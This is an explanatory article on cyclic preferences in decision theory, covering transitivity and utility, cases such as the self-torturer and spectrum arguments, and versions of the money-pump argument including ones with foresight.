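# Cyclic preferences and approximate rationality

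## Preference, transitivity and what a cycle breaks

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit its preferences and beliefs. A preference is a comparison of two options from the agent's own point of view, and the theory normally assumes that an agent's preferences rank all its options from best to worst. An agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which makes such a ranking impossible. Standard decision theory counts every cycle as irrational, however small. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have disagreed about how to describe and judge an agent whose preferences are orderly apart from occasional cycles.

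An early example is a choice of jobs. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagine a Mr. S., to whom the head of a university department offers three contracts:

- full professor at $5,000 a year
- associate professor at $5,500
- assistant professor at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, because the extra prestige outweighs $500 less in pay. He prefers the associate to the assistant professorship for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more, which is enough to outweigh the difference in rank. Davidson and colleagues accept that each reason may be good, but they claim that no reasons could justify holding all three preferences together.

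### The basic relations

The definitions all start from one relation, "at least as preferred as". For any two options A and B, there are four cases: the relation holds only from A to B, only from B to A, in both directions, or in neither.

| Does the agent rank A at least as high as B? | Does it rank B at least as high as A? | Then the agent |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strictly prefers A to B |
| no | yes | strictly prefers B to A |
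| yes | yes | is indifferent between A and B |
| no | no | has a preferential gap between A and B |

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) suggest thinking of preferences as the answers to a questionnaire about every pair of options. The answers record which option the agent ranks higher, but not how strongly the agent prefers it.

Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, since someone with no preference between an apple and an orange may be in either state. A small improvement to one option distinguishes them. If she ranks the fruits equally, adding a coin to the apple will make her prefer it. If she still cannot decide, she has a gap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) instead makes one option slightly worse, and treats an apparent gap as indifference if the smallest worsening would close it.

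Preferences are *complete* when they cover every pair of options. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an agent who may have no view on whether it is better for two more people in the world to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. A weaker requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that the agent could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking any other rule. Cyclic preferences fail even this requirement, because the agent's existing preferences conflict and adding more cannot remove the conflict.

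Preferences are *transitive* if, for any three options A, B and C, a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. They are *acyclic* if no chain of strict preferences returns to its start. All transitive preferences are acyclic. Mr. S. ranks the full professorship above the associate professorship, and the associate above the assistant. Transitivity would require him to rank the full professorship at least as high as the assistant professorship, but he does not.

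Acyclic preferences need not be transitive, though. Suppose a colleague of Mr. S. shares his first two preferences but finds that $1,000 exactly makes up for two steps in rank, so she is indifferent between the full and the assistant professorship. She strictly prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, which is not a cycle. But since she ranks the assistant professorship level with the full one, and the full one above the associate, transitivity requires her to rank the assistant professorship at least as high as the associate. She ranks it lower. Other cases of this kind arise from differences too small to notice. Gustafsson points out that an argument against cycles does not apply to such preferences, and that writers who defend transitivity often omit the further argument needed to rule them out.

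The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) applies "cyclic" to any loop that contains at least one strict preference, which would include the colleague as well as Mr. S. The narrower sense, which requires every preference in the loop to be strict, distinguishes two failures that have different consequences.

### When numbers can stand for preferences

Economists and decision theorists usually represent preferences with numbers instead of lists of comparisons. A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. A preferred option therefore has a higher number, and equally ranked options have the same number. A basic theorem shows that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

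One half of the proof follows directly from the ordering of numbers. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so preferences that match numbers must cover every pair of options. And if one number is at least as large as a second, and the second is at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third, so the preferences must also be transitive.

For the other half, there is a recipe. Give each option a score equal to the number of options, itself included, that it ranks at least as high as. Suppose the agent ranks A at least as high as B. By transitivity, whatever B ranks at least as high as, A does too, so A's score is no lower than B's. If the preference for A is strict, A's score is higher, because A counts itself and B does not count A. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases, so the scores match the preferences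 throughout. For a professor who cares only about rank, the recipe gives the full professorship 3, the associate 2 and the assistant 1. (Lecture slides from Columbia University prove the same result by induction on the number of options.)

These numbers represent only the order of the options. Scores of 100, 99 and 1 would represent the rank-minded professor's preferences just as well as 3, 2 and 1, and neither set shows how much more he wants one post than another. Averages of such numbers therefore can't reliably rank gambles. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the 5 as 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first. Measuring the strength of a preference requires more information, such as the agent's preferences among gambles or how much money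 it would pay.

### What the cycle breaks

For Mr. S. no numbers fit. A utility function would need

u(full) > u(associate) > u(assistant) > u(full),

and no number is larger than itself. The scoring recipe shows the failure from another side. Each of his three posts ranks at least as high as itself and one other, so each scores 2, and the scores present him as indifferent among three jobs when he has a strict preference between every two of them. His colleague has no utility function either. The recipe gives her associate and assistant professorships 2 apiece, though she prefers the first.

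Davidson and colleagues rest their case on a second problem, which is that a cycle can leave an agent with no rational choice. They argue that one important purpose of a preference ranking is to serve as a basis for choosing, and that a rational choice is an option to which the agent prefers nothing else on offer. Mr. S. has no such option, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, the associate to the assistant, and the full to the associate. In their example, the department head then sells him one exchange of contracts after another. This is an early version of the money-pump argument, but Gustafsson suggests that they may have meant only to illustrate the regret that would follow any choice from the menu.

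The colleague does not face this second problem. She can take the full professorship, since she prefers neither of the other posts to it. Acyclicity alone, a condition that also appears in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), guarantees such an option on every finite menu. Suppose an agent starts with any option on the menu and keeps moving to one they prefer. Because the menu is finite, they must eventually either reach an option to which they prefer no other or return to an earlier one, in which case their preferences contain a cycle. Conversely, if there is a cycle, then on the menu made up of just its members, the agent prefers some other option to each one.

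So choice requires weaker conditions on preferences than a utility function does. The colleague's preferences still cause a milder problem. She is indifferent between the full and the assistant professorship, so when only those two are available she can defend choosing either. When the associate post is also available, she can defend choosing only the full professorship, because she prefers the associate post to the assistant one.

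The force of the case of Mr. S. depends on whether a rational agent must follow the rule that Davidson and colleagues lay down. Gustafsson discusses an alternative, the uncovered-choice rule, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some rival to it and also prefers that rival to everything the option beats. This rule excludes none of the three contracts. The assistant professorship beats the full one, for instance, but loses to the associate post, which the full professorship beats. Mr. S. may therefore sign any of the three, though the rule would still keep him from signing an inferior copy of the full professorship at slightly lower pay. A defender of the 1955 argument can answer that the rule merely lets him take a job while preferring another that he could have had. The argument establishes that his preferences cannot guide this choice in the ordinary way, but concluding that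 they are irrational requires the further premise that rational preferences can always guide choice in that way.

A single cycle anywhere in a set of options rules out a utility function for the whole set, but it prevents choice only from particular menus. Mr. S. can choose between any two of the contracts without difficulty, and if he is offered a fourth that he prefers to all three, he can take it despite the cycle.

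### Three ways of being slightly cyclic

That difference in reach leaves room for an agent whose preferences go wrong only a little. "A little" can mean at least three things.

A cycle may involve only a few of a person's comparisons. Suppose that a film-goer compares ten films two at a time, which takes 45 comparisons, and that 44 of her answers fit one ranking. The exception is that she picks her fifth-ranked film over her third, because comparing the two reminds her that the third is very long. She therefore prefers the third to the fourth, the fourth to the fifth, and the fifth to the third, and this is her only cycle. She still has a favourite among the ten, and leaving out any one of the three films would restore a perfect ranking of the other nine. She lacks a best choice only when a menu includes all three of these films and neither of her top two.

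Each comparison may have **small stakes**. A regular at a café prefers the cheese sandwich to the egg, the egg to the ham, and the ham to the cheese, but would never pay more than ten cents to exchange one for another. This cycle is not slight in the first sense, because it includes every comparison on the short menu. It is slight in the second sense, but a bare list of preferences could not show this because it leaves out their strength, which the ten-cent limit measures. Gustafsson holds that small stakes are no excuse, because paying any sum for what one could have kept for free is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational, whatever the size of the loss.

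A cycle may instead appear only rarely. A commuter chooses the train over the bus on Monday, the bus over his bicycle on Tuesday, and the bicycle over the train on Wednesday. In most other weeks he would have chosen the train over the bicycle on Wednesday.

This last case is the hardest to pin down, because it may contain no cycle at all. If Wednesday was sunny, biking on Wednesday may be a different option from biking in Tuesday's rain. Davidson and colleagues make the same move when a person's valuations change with time. They treat the option at the later time as a new one, and the apparent cycle disappears. But they also see a danger in this move. Choices happen one after another, so each could come from a consistent momentary ranking, and anyone who equates preferences with single choices could never establish how a person ranks more than two options. They therefore take preferences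 to be dispositions that last over a period, with choices as evidence for them. On this view, Mr. S.'s three choices are evidence that his preferences are cyclic, but Davidson and colleagues would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind about the first and third contracts along the way. Similarly, we can't tell from three choices whether the commuter has lasting preferences that cycle in certain moods or transitive preferences that shift from day to day.

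A person's cycle can be slight in one of the three senses but not in the others. If the department head had offered a hundred posts, and Mr. S. had ranked them consistently except for these three, his cycle would take up 3 of 4,950 comparisons, which is very slight in the first sense. But the last of those preferences depends on a $1,000 difference in salary, a fifth of what a full professor earns, and he might repeat all three preferences whenever anyone asked.

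The representation theorem takes no account of this. Preferences either meet its conditions or fail them, and the conditions become much harder to meet as the number of options grows. With three options and no ties, there are eight ways to answer the three pairwise questions. Davidson and colleagues list the six that transitivity allows, using timocracy, oligarchy and democracy as their options; the other two are cycles, one in each direction. With ten options there are about 35 trillion ways to answer, and only some 3.6 million of them are transitive, roughly one in ten million. Real people do not answer at random, so their chances are far better, but a single misplaced answer can be enough to fail. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that actual people may have cyclic preferences, but notes a strong tradition, above all in economics, of treating full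 transitivity as a precondition of rationality. By that standard the film-goer, 44 of whose 45 answers fit a single ranking, has no more of a utility function than someone who answered by tossing a coin and produced many cycles. Yet that ranking would predict nearly all her choices, and the theorem does not show how far it can be relied on.

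## Cases in which cyclic preferences seem reasonable

Davidson and colleagues denied that any reasons could justify all three of Mr. S.'s preferences together. Other writers have described people who seem to have such reasons. Some of these arguments concern preference, which is an attitude, while others concern betterness, a relation between options that may hold regardless of what anyone prefers. A person may therefore prefer the worse of two options without knowing that it is worse.

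### Counting criteria

Cycles arise easily when a person judges options on several criteria. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) draws on an informal experiment in which 62 college students compared three imaginary marriage partners.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
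| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Suppose a student thinks the three criteria are equally important and prefers whichever candidate is better on two of them. She prefers A to B for intelligence and wealth, B to C for intelligence and looks, and C to A for looks and wealth. To apply this rule, she only needs to know who is ahead on each criterion, not by how much.

*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) reports that 17 of the 62 students gave a cycle, all in the direction just described. If both directions had been equally likely, all 17 would have run that way only about once in 131,000 times, and May took the result as evidence that these students were counting criteria. The other 45 ranked the candidates without a cycle, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot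 reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation". The experiment alone supports a weaker conclusion, since nearly three-quarters of the students gave answers that a utility function could represent, and all of the choices were hypothetical.

The table has the same form as a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described in the eighteenth century. In the paradox, three voters take the place of the three criteria. The first ranks the candidates A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles occasionally occur in real elections. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis City Council, the ranked ballots put Yusra Arab ahead of Cam Gordon, Gordon ahead of Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley ahead of Arab.

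Few theorists call an electorate irrational for such a cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that the economist Peter Fishburn even argued that it is unreasonable to require transitivity in group choice, because it conflicts with majority rule. But a group has an ethical reason to count its members' votes equally, and it hardly has preferences of its own, so the cycle is a product of the voting rule. The student does have her own preferences, and she can weigh one criterion against another, with no ethical duty to treat looks and wealth as equal voters.

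Counting criteria may also fail to track what she cares about. Each candidate in the table comes first on one criterion, second on another and last on the third. Someone who judged each candidate separately, using only these positions, would have to rank them equally. Counting criteria turns that tie into three strict preferences. A beats B by one place each on intelligence and wealth but loses by two places on looks, and the count ignores the sizes of these gaps. Bar-Hillel and Margalit see some merit in this, since a person who must choose among equals may want grounds for the choice. Such grounds can justify taking A when only A and B are available, but they don't show that A ranks higher.

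Almost anyone would choose an option that is ahead on eleven of twelve equally important criteria, but Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that this rule can also produce a cycle, given at least twelve options. Suppose the first criterion ranks the options from 1 to 12, the second from 2 to 12 and then 1, the third from 3 to 12 and then 1 and 2, and so on. Option 1 beats option 2 on every criterion except the second, option 2 beats option 3 on every criterion except the third, and so on, until option 12 beats option 1 on every criterion except the first. In each comparison, the eleven wins are by one place and the one loss is by eleven places. The loss need not outweigh the wins, because positions do not measure value, but a person who counts only wins will not notice if it does.

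Sometimes the attraction of a rule is simply that it saves effort. Bar-Hillel and Margalit borrow an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are unreliable. He treats candidates within three points of each other as equally intelligent and takes the more experienced one. He then prefers a candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience to one with 117 and three years, and prefers the second to one with 120 and no experience. But he prefers the third to the first, because five points is too large a gap to ignore. (Bar-Hillel and Margalit set the limit at less than three points, but the example works only if a gap of exactly three also counts as a tie.)

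They compare such a rule to rounding in arithmetic. Whether it is rational to use depends on what it saves and how much harm its errors do. Here the errors do little harm, since ranking the candidates by IQ alone would reverse only pairs who were close anyway. The employer therefore has a good reason to use the rule, even though it produces a cycle as a side effect.

### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next. Each week he may stay where he is or advance one setting and receive $10,000. He may never turn the dial back, but at the start of each week he can try out different settings before deciding. The puzzle has three premises:

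1. At every setting below the last, he prefers to advance one step, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse.
2. He prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million, because the pain at 1,000 is so bad.
3. These preferences are not irrational, separately or together.

The first two premises imply that his preferences form a cycle through every setting. Quinn thought that most people are in a similar position, since they like to eat but also care how they look. White (2017) gives the example of doughnuts. Eating one today brings a definite pleasure and negligible harm, but eating many over time does harm that outweighs the pleasures.

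Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 by attacking the first premise, in an argument that Tenenbaum and Raffman set out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He describes the first and last settings differently, so he must use some description more often for one setting than for its neighbour. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he should take this as evidence that the second setting hurts more. Advancing then increases his expected pain, even if he cannot feel the difference in a single comparison, and at some point the money no longer makes up for the increase.

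Let v(n) be the value of setting n to him, counting both pain and money. If v(1,000) is lower than v(0), the 1,000 changes in value along the way add up to a negative number, so at least one of them is negative, and he should refuse that step. But this reply assumes that he can value every setting on a single scale, and whether he can is the point in dispute. The frequencies give a separate reason to believe in the hidden harm.

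Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the frequencies reflect what the man cares about. He may care only about how he feels now, which does not include the words he would use on other occasions. They also think the puzzle survives if each step hurts slightly more, since a large sum still seems worth a slight increase in pain. Arntzenius and McCarthy expect the value of extra money to decline until it no longer makes up for even a slight pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the man might want to give everything back before he reached that point. This is impossible on the scale v, because he could not fall below his starting value without first taking a step that lowered his value. Their answer therefore works only if the values of the steps do not add up to the value of the whole series.

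In a second case, there is no hidden difference between one step and the next. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If that chance is 1 in 50,000, someone who smokes twenty a day for twenty years has about a 95 per cent chance of developing cancer. She may prefer each next cigarette to going without, yet prefer never smoking to smoking for decades. If her preferences are stable, each choice is like the last, so orthodox theory seems to permit only smoking every time or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find it hard to believe that someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits must be irrational. A defender of the orthodox view can reply that if decades of smoking are not worth the risk, then no single cigarette is worth its share of that risk.

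Tenenbaum and Raffman's most persuasive objection concerns an offer made only once. Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the pain at one of the settings on the self-torturer's device. Trustworthy researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he cannot detect. It seems permissible for him to accept. But if there is a setting at which the self-torturer should refuse to advance, and Barry's pain matches it, then on the orthodox view Barry should refuse too, because he faces the same two outcomes. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a good solution should permit a person to take any one step in isolation, but still require the self-torturer to stop before the last setting. They call this principle Non-Segmentation.

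Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) defend transitivity by explaining why people accept each step. They argue that the story contradicts itself if no step ever has a perceptible drawback. If some steps have a small perceptible drawback, people accept them by ignoring any respect in which two options are very similar and deciding on the respect in which they differ. This rule of thumb is usually harmless, like the employer's. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rational person who sees the result of following it for a thousand steps will revise some of these preferences.

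Tenenbaum and Raffman keep the self-torturer's preferences as they are and revise the account of what he should do. They compare him to a person writing a book. Her project requires her to write on enough occasions, but no single occasion is necessary, and on many of them she would rather read another newspaper article. The project also permits her to put the newspaper down even when reading one more article would not prevent her from finishing the book. The self-torturer has the project of living a life relatively free of pain. This requires him to stop in time and permits him to stop at a point where, considered alone, another step looks better. If he never stops, his conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single step is.

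Critics have questioned whether people have projects of this kind. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that the interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, because it gives some weight to every reduction in pain and has no blurred threshold at which pain becomes unacceptable. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016) that vague projects cannot justify a radical revision of decision theory if they are only instances of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied that the self-torturer's puzzle rests on the sorites, but Elson argues that their case fails for that puzzle too.

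Even if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, they offer only a limited defence of the cycle. They grant that intransitive preferences may be rational, but they think that a list of the man's pairwise preferences leaves out something important. If he could choose one setting from the whole dial, he would never choose the highest, yet he would end up there by following his pairwise preferences.

### Spectrum arguments

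The self-torturer's cycle depends partly on what he can feel. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, developing an idea of Derek Parfit's, built cycles from differences that anyone could notice, and they aimed them at betterness. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives a compact version. A series of painful experiences begins with three days of severe torture and ends with a hangnail that lasts for a very long time. Each experience is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts much longer. The argument then runs:

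1. Each experience is worse than the one before, because the extra length outweighs the slight reduction in intensity.
2. The hangnail is better than the torture, because no length of mild discomfort is as bad as torture.
3. If "worse than" is transitive, the first premise makes the hangnail worse than the torture.

Someone who accepts the first two premises must give up transitivity. Temkin's explanation is that the relevant criteria, or their importance, may vary with the pair of options. Duration matters a great deal when comparing two pains of similar intensity, but much less when comparing agony with a hangnail. On this view, an experience has no fixed amount of badness across comparisons. Baumann notes that the view is open to the charge of triviality, since nobody should expect transitivity if the rules change between comparisons. John Broome objects more fundamentally that "better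 than" means having more goodness, so it must be transitive, just as "taller than" is.

To support a conclusion about preference, the argument also needs the premise that a rational person prefers whichever of two options she knows to be better. If that is true and betterness runs in a cycle, her preferences should cycle as well. Someone who agrees with Broome about betterness may still allow preferences to cycle, but will need a different argument for it.

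One way to save transitivity is to reject the first premise for at least one pair of neighbours. The two pains might be incomparable, so that neither is worse and they are not equally bad, or it might be indeterminate which is worse. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2018) accept that this blocks the argument but think it has a serious drawback. Suppose that no hangnail, however long it lasts, is worse than three days of torture. If "worse than" is transitive, and each pain in the series could be made worse than the one before by lasting long enough, then some hangnail would be worse than the torture. So at some point in the series, no amount of the slightly milder pain is definitely worse than the pain before it. A few days' difference in length could easily leave a comparison unsettled, but it is harder to accept that a million years of nearly the same agony would.

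Another reply draws on the sorites, in which people accept every step of an argument about heaps and still reject its conclusion. A long series of plausible steps is therefore weak evidence that all of them are true. Baumann answers a similar objection to his own argument by noting that the sorites depends on a vague word such as "good", whereas arguments about transitivity use the comparative "better". This difference is real, but it restores little confidence in the first premise, because people who judge a dozen neighbouring pairs by the same quick comparison of length and intensity may make the same mistake each time.

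### When the alternative changes the value

Temkin's idea that an option's value depends on its rival has a clear application to gambling. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three random scores that the statistician Colin Blyth devised, which can be pictured as three spinners:

- A always scores 3.
- B scores 2 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4.
- C scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 4 with probability 0.6.

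A gambler is offered two of three spinners, A, B and C. He chooses one, an opponent takes the other, and the higher score wins a fixed prize. A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 64 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. The gambler should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because any other pattern of choices would lower his chance of winning.

His preferences don't have to cycle for his choices to do so, because he wants the best chance of the prize, and "A against B" is a different bet from "A against C". Ranked by his chance of winning, the six possible bets form a single order with some ties, from B against C at 64 per cent to C against B at 36 per cent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest more generally that choices may sometimes cycle while preferences never do, though they admit that they have no independent way to find out a person's preferences.

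Blyth applied the same reasoning to pies. A diner might know that apple pie is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry usually tastier than cherry, and cherry usually tastier than apple, and might prefer the pie in each pair that is more likely to be tastier. Another statistician, John Pratt, replied that the example discredits this way of choosing, not transitivity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend the diner's right to pursue whatever he likes, but they doubt that many diners are like this. A gambler is paid for winning, but a diner has to eat the pie he chooses, and most people would rather eat a delicious pie that was second best than a horrible one that was the best available. Someone who minds missing a better pie is an exception, because regret is part of the outcome for that person.

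### Differences that do not add up

Baumann's own argument is about preference and does not rely on imperceptible steps or changing rules. Fred sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He remembers that he could have spaghetti for $4, and then that he could have saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But a difference of $4 does matter, and he does not like saltimbocca enough to pay that much extra, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Mr. S. reasoned in much the same way about his salary.

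Baumann puts numbers on the differences between options instead of on the options themselves. For a move from x to y, let D_taste(x, y) be the gain in taste and D_money(x, y) the gain in money, with losses as negative numbers. Fred prefers y to x exactly when

D_taste(x, y) + D_money(x, y) > 0.

| Move | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
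| saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred prefers each move. The taste differences add up, since two gains of 0.3 equal the loss of 0.6, but the money differences don't. Paying an extra $2 twice lowers his totals by 0.002 in all, while saving the same $4 at once adds 0.799, about 400 times as much. If saving $4 added only 0.002, the last total would be −0.598 and Fred would keep the saltimbocca. In this model, when the differences on every criterion add up, the totals around any loop sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

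Baumann calls a criterion like Fred's view of money non-linear. He argues that when a person judges by two or more criteria, and at least one is sufficiently non-linear, their preferences may cycle without being irrational. He does not claim that rationality requires the cycle. He accepts that a man who judges fruit by taste alone is irrational if he prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, because nothing about the choice explains the pattern.

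The natural objection is that Fred should decide how much each lunch is worth to him, price included, and then compare the results, which would give him a transitive ranking. Baumann replies that options have no absolute utility and are desirable only in comparison with one another. The economist Gordon Tullock had argued that a person offered all three options must prefer one to the rest, which would contradict the cycle. Baumann denies this too, because in his view preference holds between two options at a time, so Fred has no best lunch and should just pick one. Baumann also rejects the money pump argument, because he thinks a rational person would stop paying for exchanges once he saw what was happening.

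These replies work against a critic who merely insists on transitivity. They are less effective against one who points out to Fred that the $4 that decides his last comparison is the sum of the two $2 amounts he dismissed earlier, which he can see by looking at the three prices together. Baumann has explained how Fred comes to have each preference, but not why Fred should go on treating each $2 as almost nothing once he has noticed that they add up to $4.

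Baumann acknowledges that accepting the cycle also causes a problem elsewhere in the theory of choice. Suppose a draw will decide Fred's lunch, with red, white and blue equally likely, and he can choose between two tickets.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | saltimbocca | spaghetti | pizza |
| Second ticket | spaghetti | pizza | saltimbocca |

Whichever colour comes up, Fred prefers the lunch on the first ticket. Dominance, a standard principle, implies that he should therefore prefer that ticket. But both tickets give him the same one-in-three chance of each lunch. Baumann finds it implausible to prefer one to the other and concludes that dominance needs amending for people like Fred. He also allows rational cycles only among options that are all good or all bad, because a good option is better than a neutral one and a neutral option is better than a bad one.

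### Reasons for a cycle and reasons for its steps

A person has a reason for the cycle itself only if they could see all the preferences together and still have reason to keep every one. May's students and the employer do not meet this test. Their reason for using a simple rule also allows them to reject its result once they notice the cycle and have time to weigh the options properly. A group that votes by majority may have good reason to tolerate a cycle, but the reason is fairness among its members, none of whom has cyclic preferences. The gambler has a reason to choose in a cycle without having cyclic preferences.

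The self-torturer is a harder case, because knowing about the whole series does not make any single step feel worse. If differences he cannot feel do not make him worse off, he can keep every preference in the cycle, provided that he uses something other than those preferences to decide when to stop. If they do make him worse off, as Arntzenius and McCarthy argue, the puzzle explains only why the cycle is appealing.

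Temkin and Baumann offer reasons for the cycle itself, and both depend on the claim that options have value only in comparison with others. Temkin's claim is about what is good, so on his view a person who knew all the facts and always preferred the better option would have cyclic preferences. Baumann's is about what Fred wants, and it is less secure because Fred could reconsider how much $2 matters to him.

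## The money-pump argument

A defender of transitivity can argue from what cyclic preferences would lead a person to do, without showing that every reason for a cycle is a bad one. According to the money-pump argument, someone with such preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for a thing they could have kept for free, even if they knew beforehand exactly which offers were coming. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, distinguishes the claim that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited in this way from the claim that this shows their preferences to be irrational. Most repairs to the argument concern the first claim, because critics found a way to avoid exploitation in the original version.

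### The standard pump

Gustafsson illustrates the argument with coffee. A woman can have a cup with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). She cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and of those two she prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

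She starts with A, and an exploiter offers her three trades in turn:

1. A for C, which she accepts because she prefers C to A.
2. C for B, which she accepts because she prefers B to C.
3. B for A−, which is A with a small payment, say one cent. She accepts because she prefers A to B by enough to pay a cent for it.

She now has the cup she started with and one cent less, and the exploiter can begin again.

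The third trade assumes that if a person strictly prefers one option to another, they must also prefer some slightly worse version of the first to the second. Without this premise, the woman could keep her cyclic preferences and refuse every trade that involved a loss. The loss can be financial or of any other kind she cares about.

The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. If her preference for A over B is worth less than the smallest coin, the exploiter has nothing small enough to charge her. Gustafsson answers that the exploiter can instead charge her a chance of losing the coin, and can make that chance as small as necessary. The post anticipates this and argues that arbitrarily small chances need not exist either, because producing them requires a physical method. The objection is sound, but it protects her only if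 her preference is so weak that the smallest risk of losing a cent that the exploiter could produce would outweigh it.

### Foresight

The woman accepts each of the three trades as if it were the last. This makes the standard pump unconvincing, because anyone can lose money to a person who knows more than they do. The loss counts against her preferences only if she knows the whole series of offers in advance. The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that she could then foresee the loss and stop trading.

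Using backward induction, she starts from the last offer, predicts what she would do there, and uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it.

- At the third offer she would choose between B and A−, and she would take A−.
- Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves her with C. She prefers C to A, and so also to A−, which is worse than A. She would refuse.
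- Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, and refusing it leaves her with A. She accepts.

She makes one trade, stops at C and pays nothing. Planning ahead is not enough without this kind of prediction. Suppose she decides B is acceptable and makes two trades to get it. When the exploiter then offers A− for B, she will accept, because she prefers A− to B and A is no longer available.

Rabinowicz reports that this reply made the claim of exploitation widely unpopular. He had argued similarly himself until the autumn of 1997, when he found a pump that works against people who use backward induction. It has three stages and uses the same trades, but the exploiter is persistent. If the woman refuses a trade, he offers it again at the next stage, and if she accepts, he moves on to the next trade.

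She will accept whatever he offers at the last stage, because each trade gives her something she prefers to what she holds. She knows this, so she can work out where each earlier choice leads.

| Stage | She holds | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with | She |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second | C | A− | B | accepts |
| second | A | B | C | accepts |
| first | A | A− | B | accepts |

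She accepts all three trades and ends with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing every time.

The weak point is that she must trust her own future choices. Backward induction implies that refusing the first trade is irrational, but it assumes that she would choose rationally afterwards. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) explains that someone who has just acted irrationally may have reason to doubt that she will be rational next time, and she may in fact not be.

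This doubt is enough to stop the pump. Suppose she expects that, if she accepted the first trade, she would then irrationally refuse the other two and end with C. If she refuses the first trade instead, she can accept the next two and end with B, which she prefers to C. So it is rational for her to refuse the first trade, and she pays nothing. Her expectations are consistent, because she expects to act irrationally only after accepting the first trade, which would itself be irrational.

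### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and ending the series as soon as she accepts one. The woman again starts with A. The exploiter first offers to take a cent and go away, leaving her with A−. If she refuses, he offers B for A. If she refuses that, he offers C for A. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A. She reasons as follows, starting from the last offer.

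| Offer | If she accepts, she gets | If she refuses, she expects | She |
|---|---|---|---|
| third | C | A | accepts |
| second | B | C | accepts |
| first | A− | B | accepts |

So she pays a cent to keep the cup she already has, because otherwise she would trade A for B at her next choice.

Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can defend the result without assuming anything about how she would behave after an irrational move. They need only assume that she stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points she can reach by rational moves.

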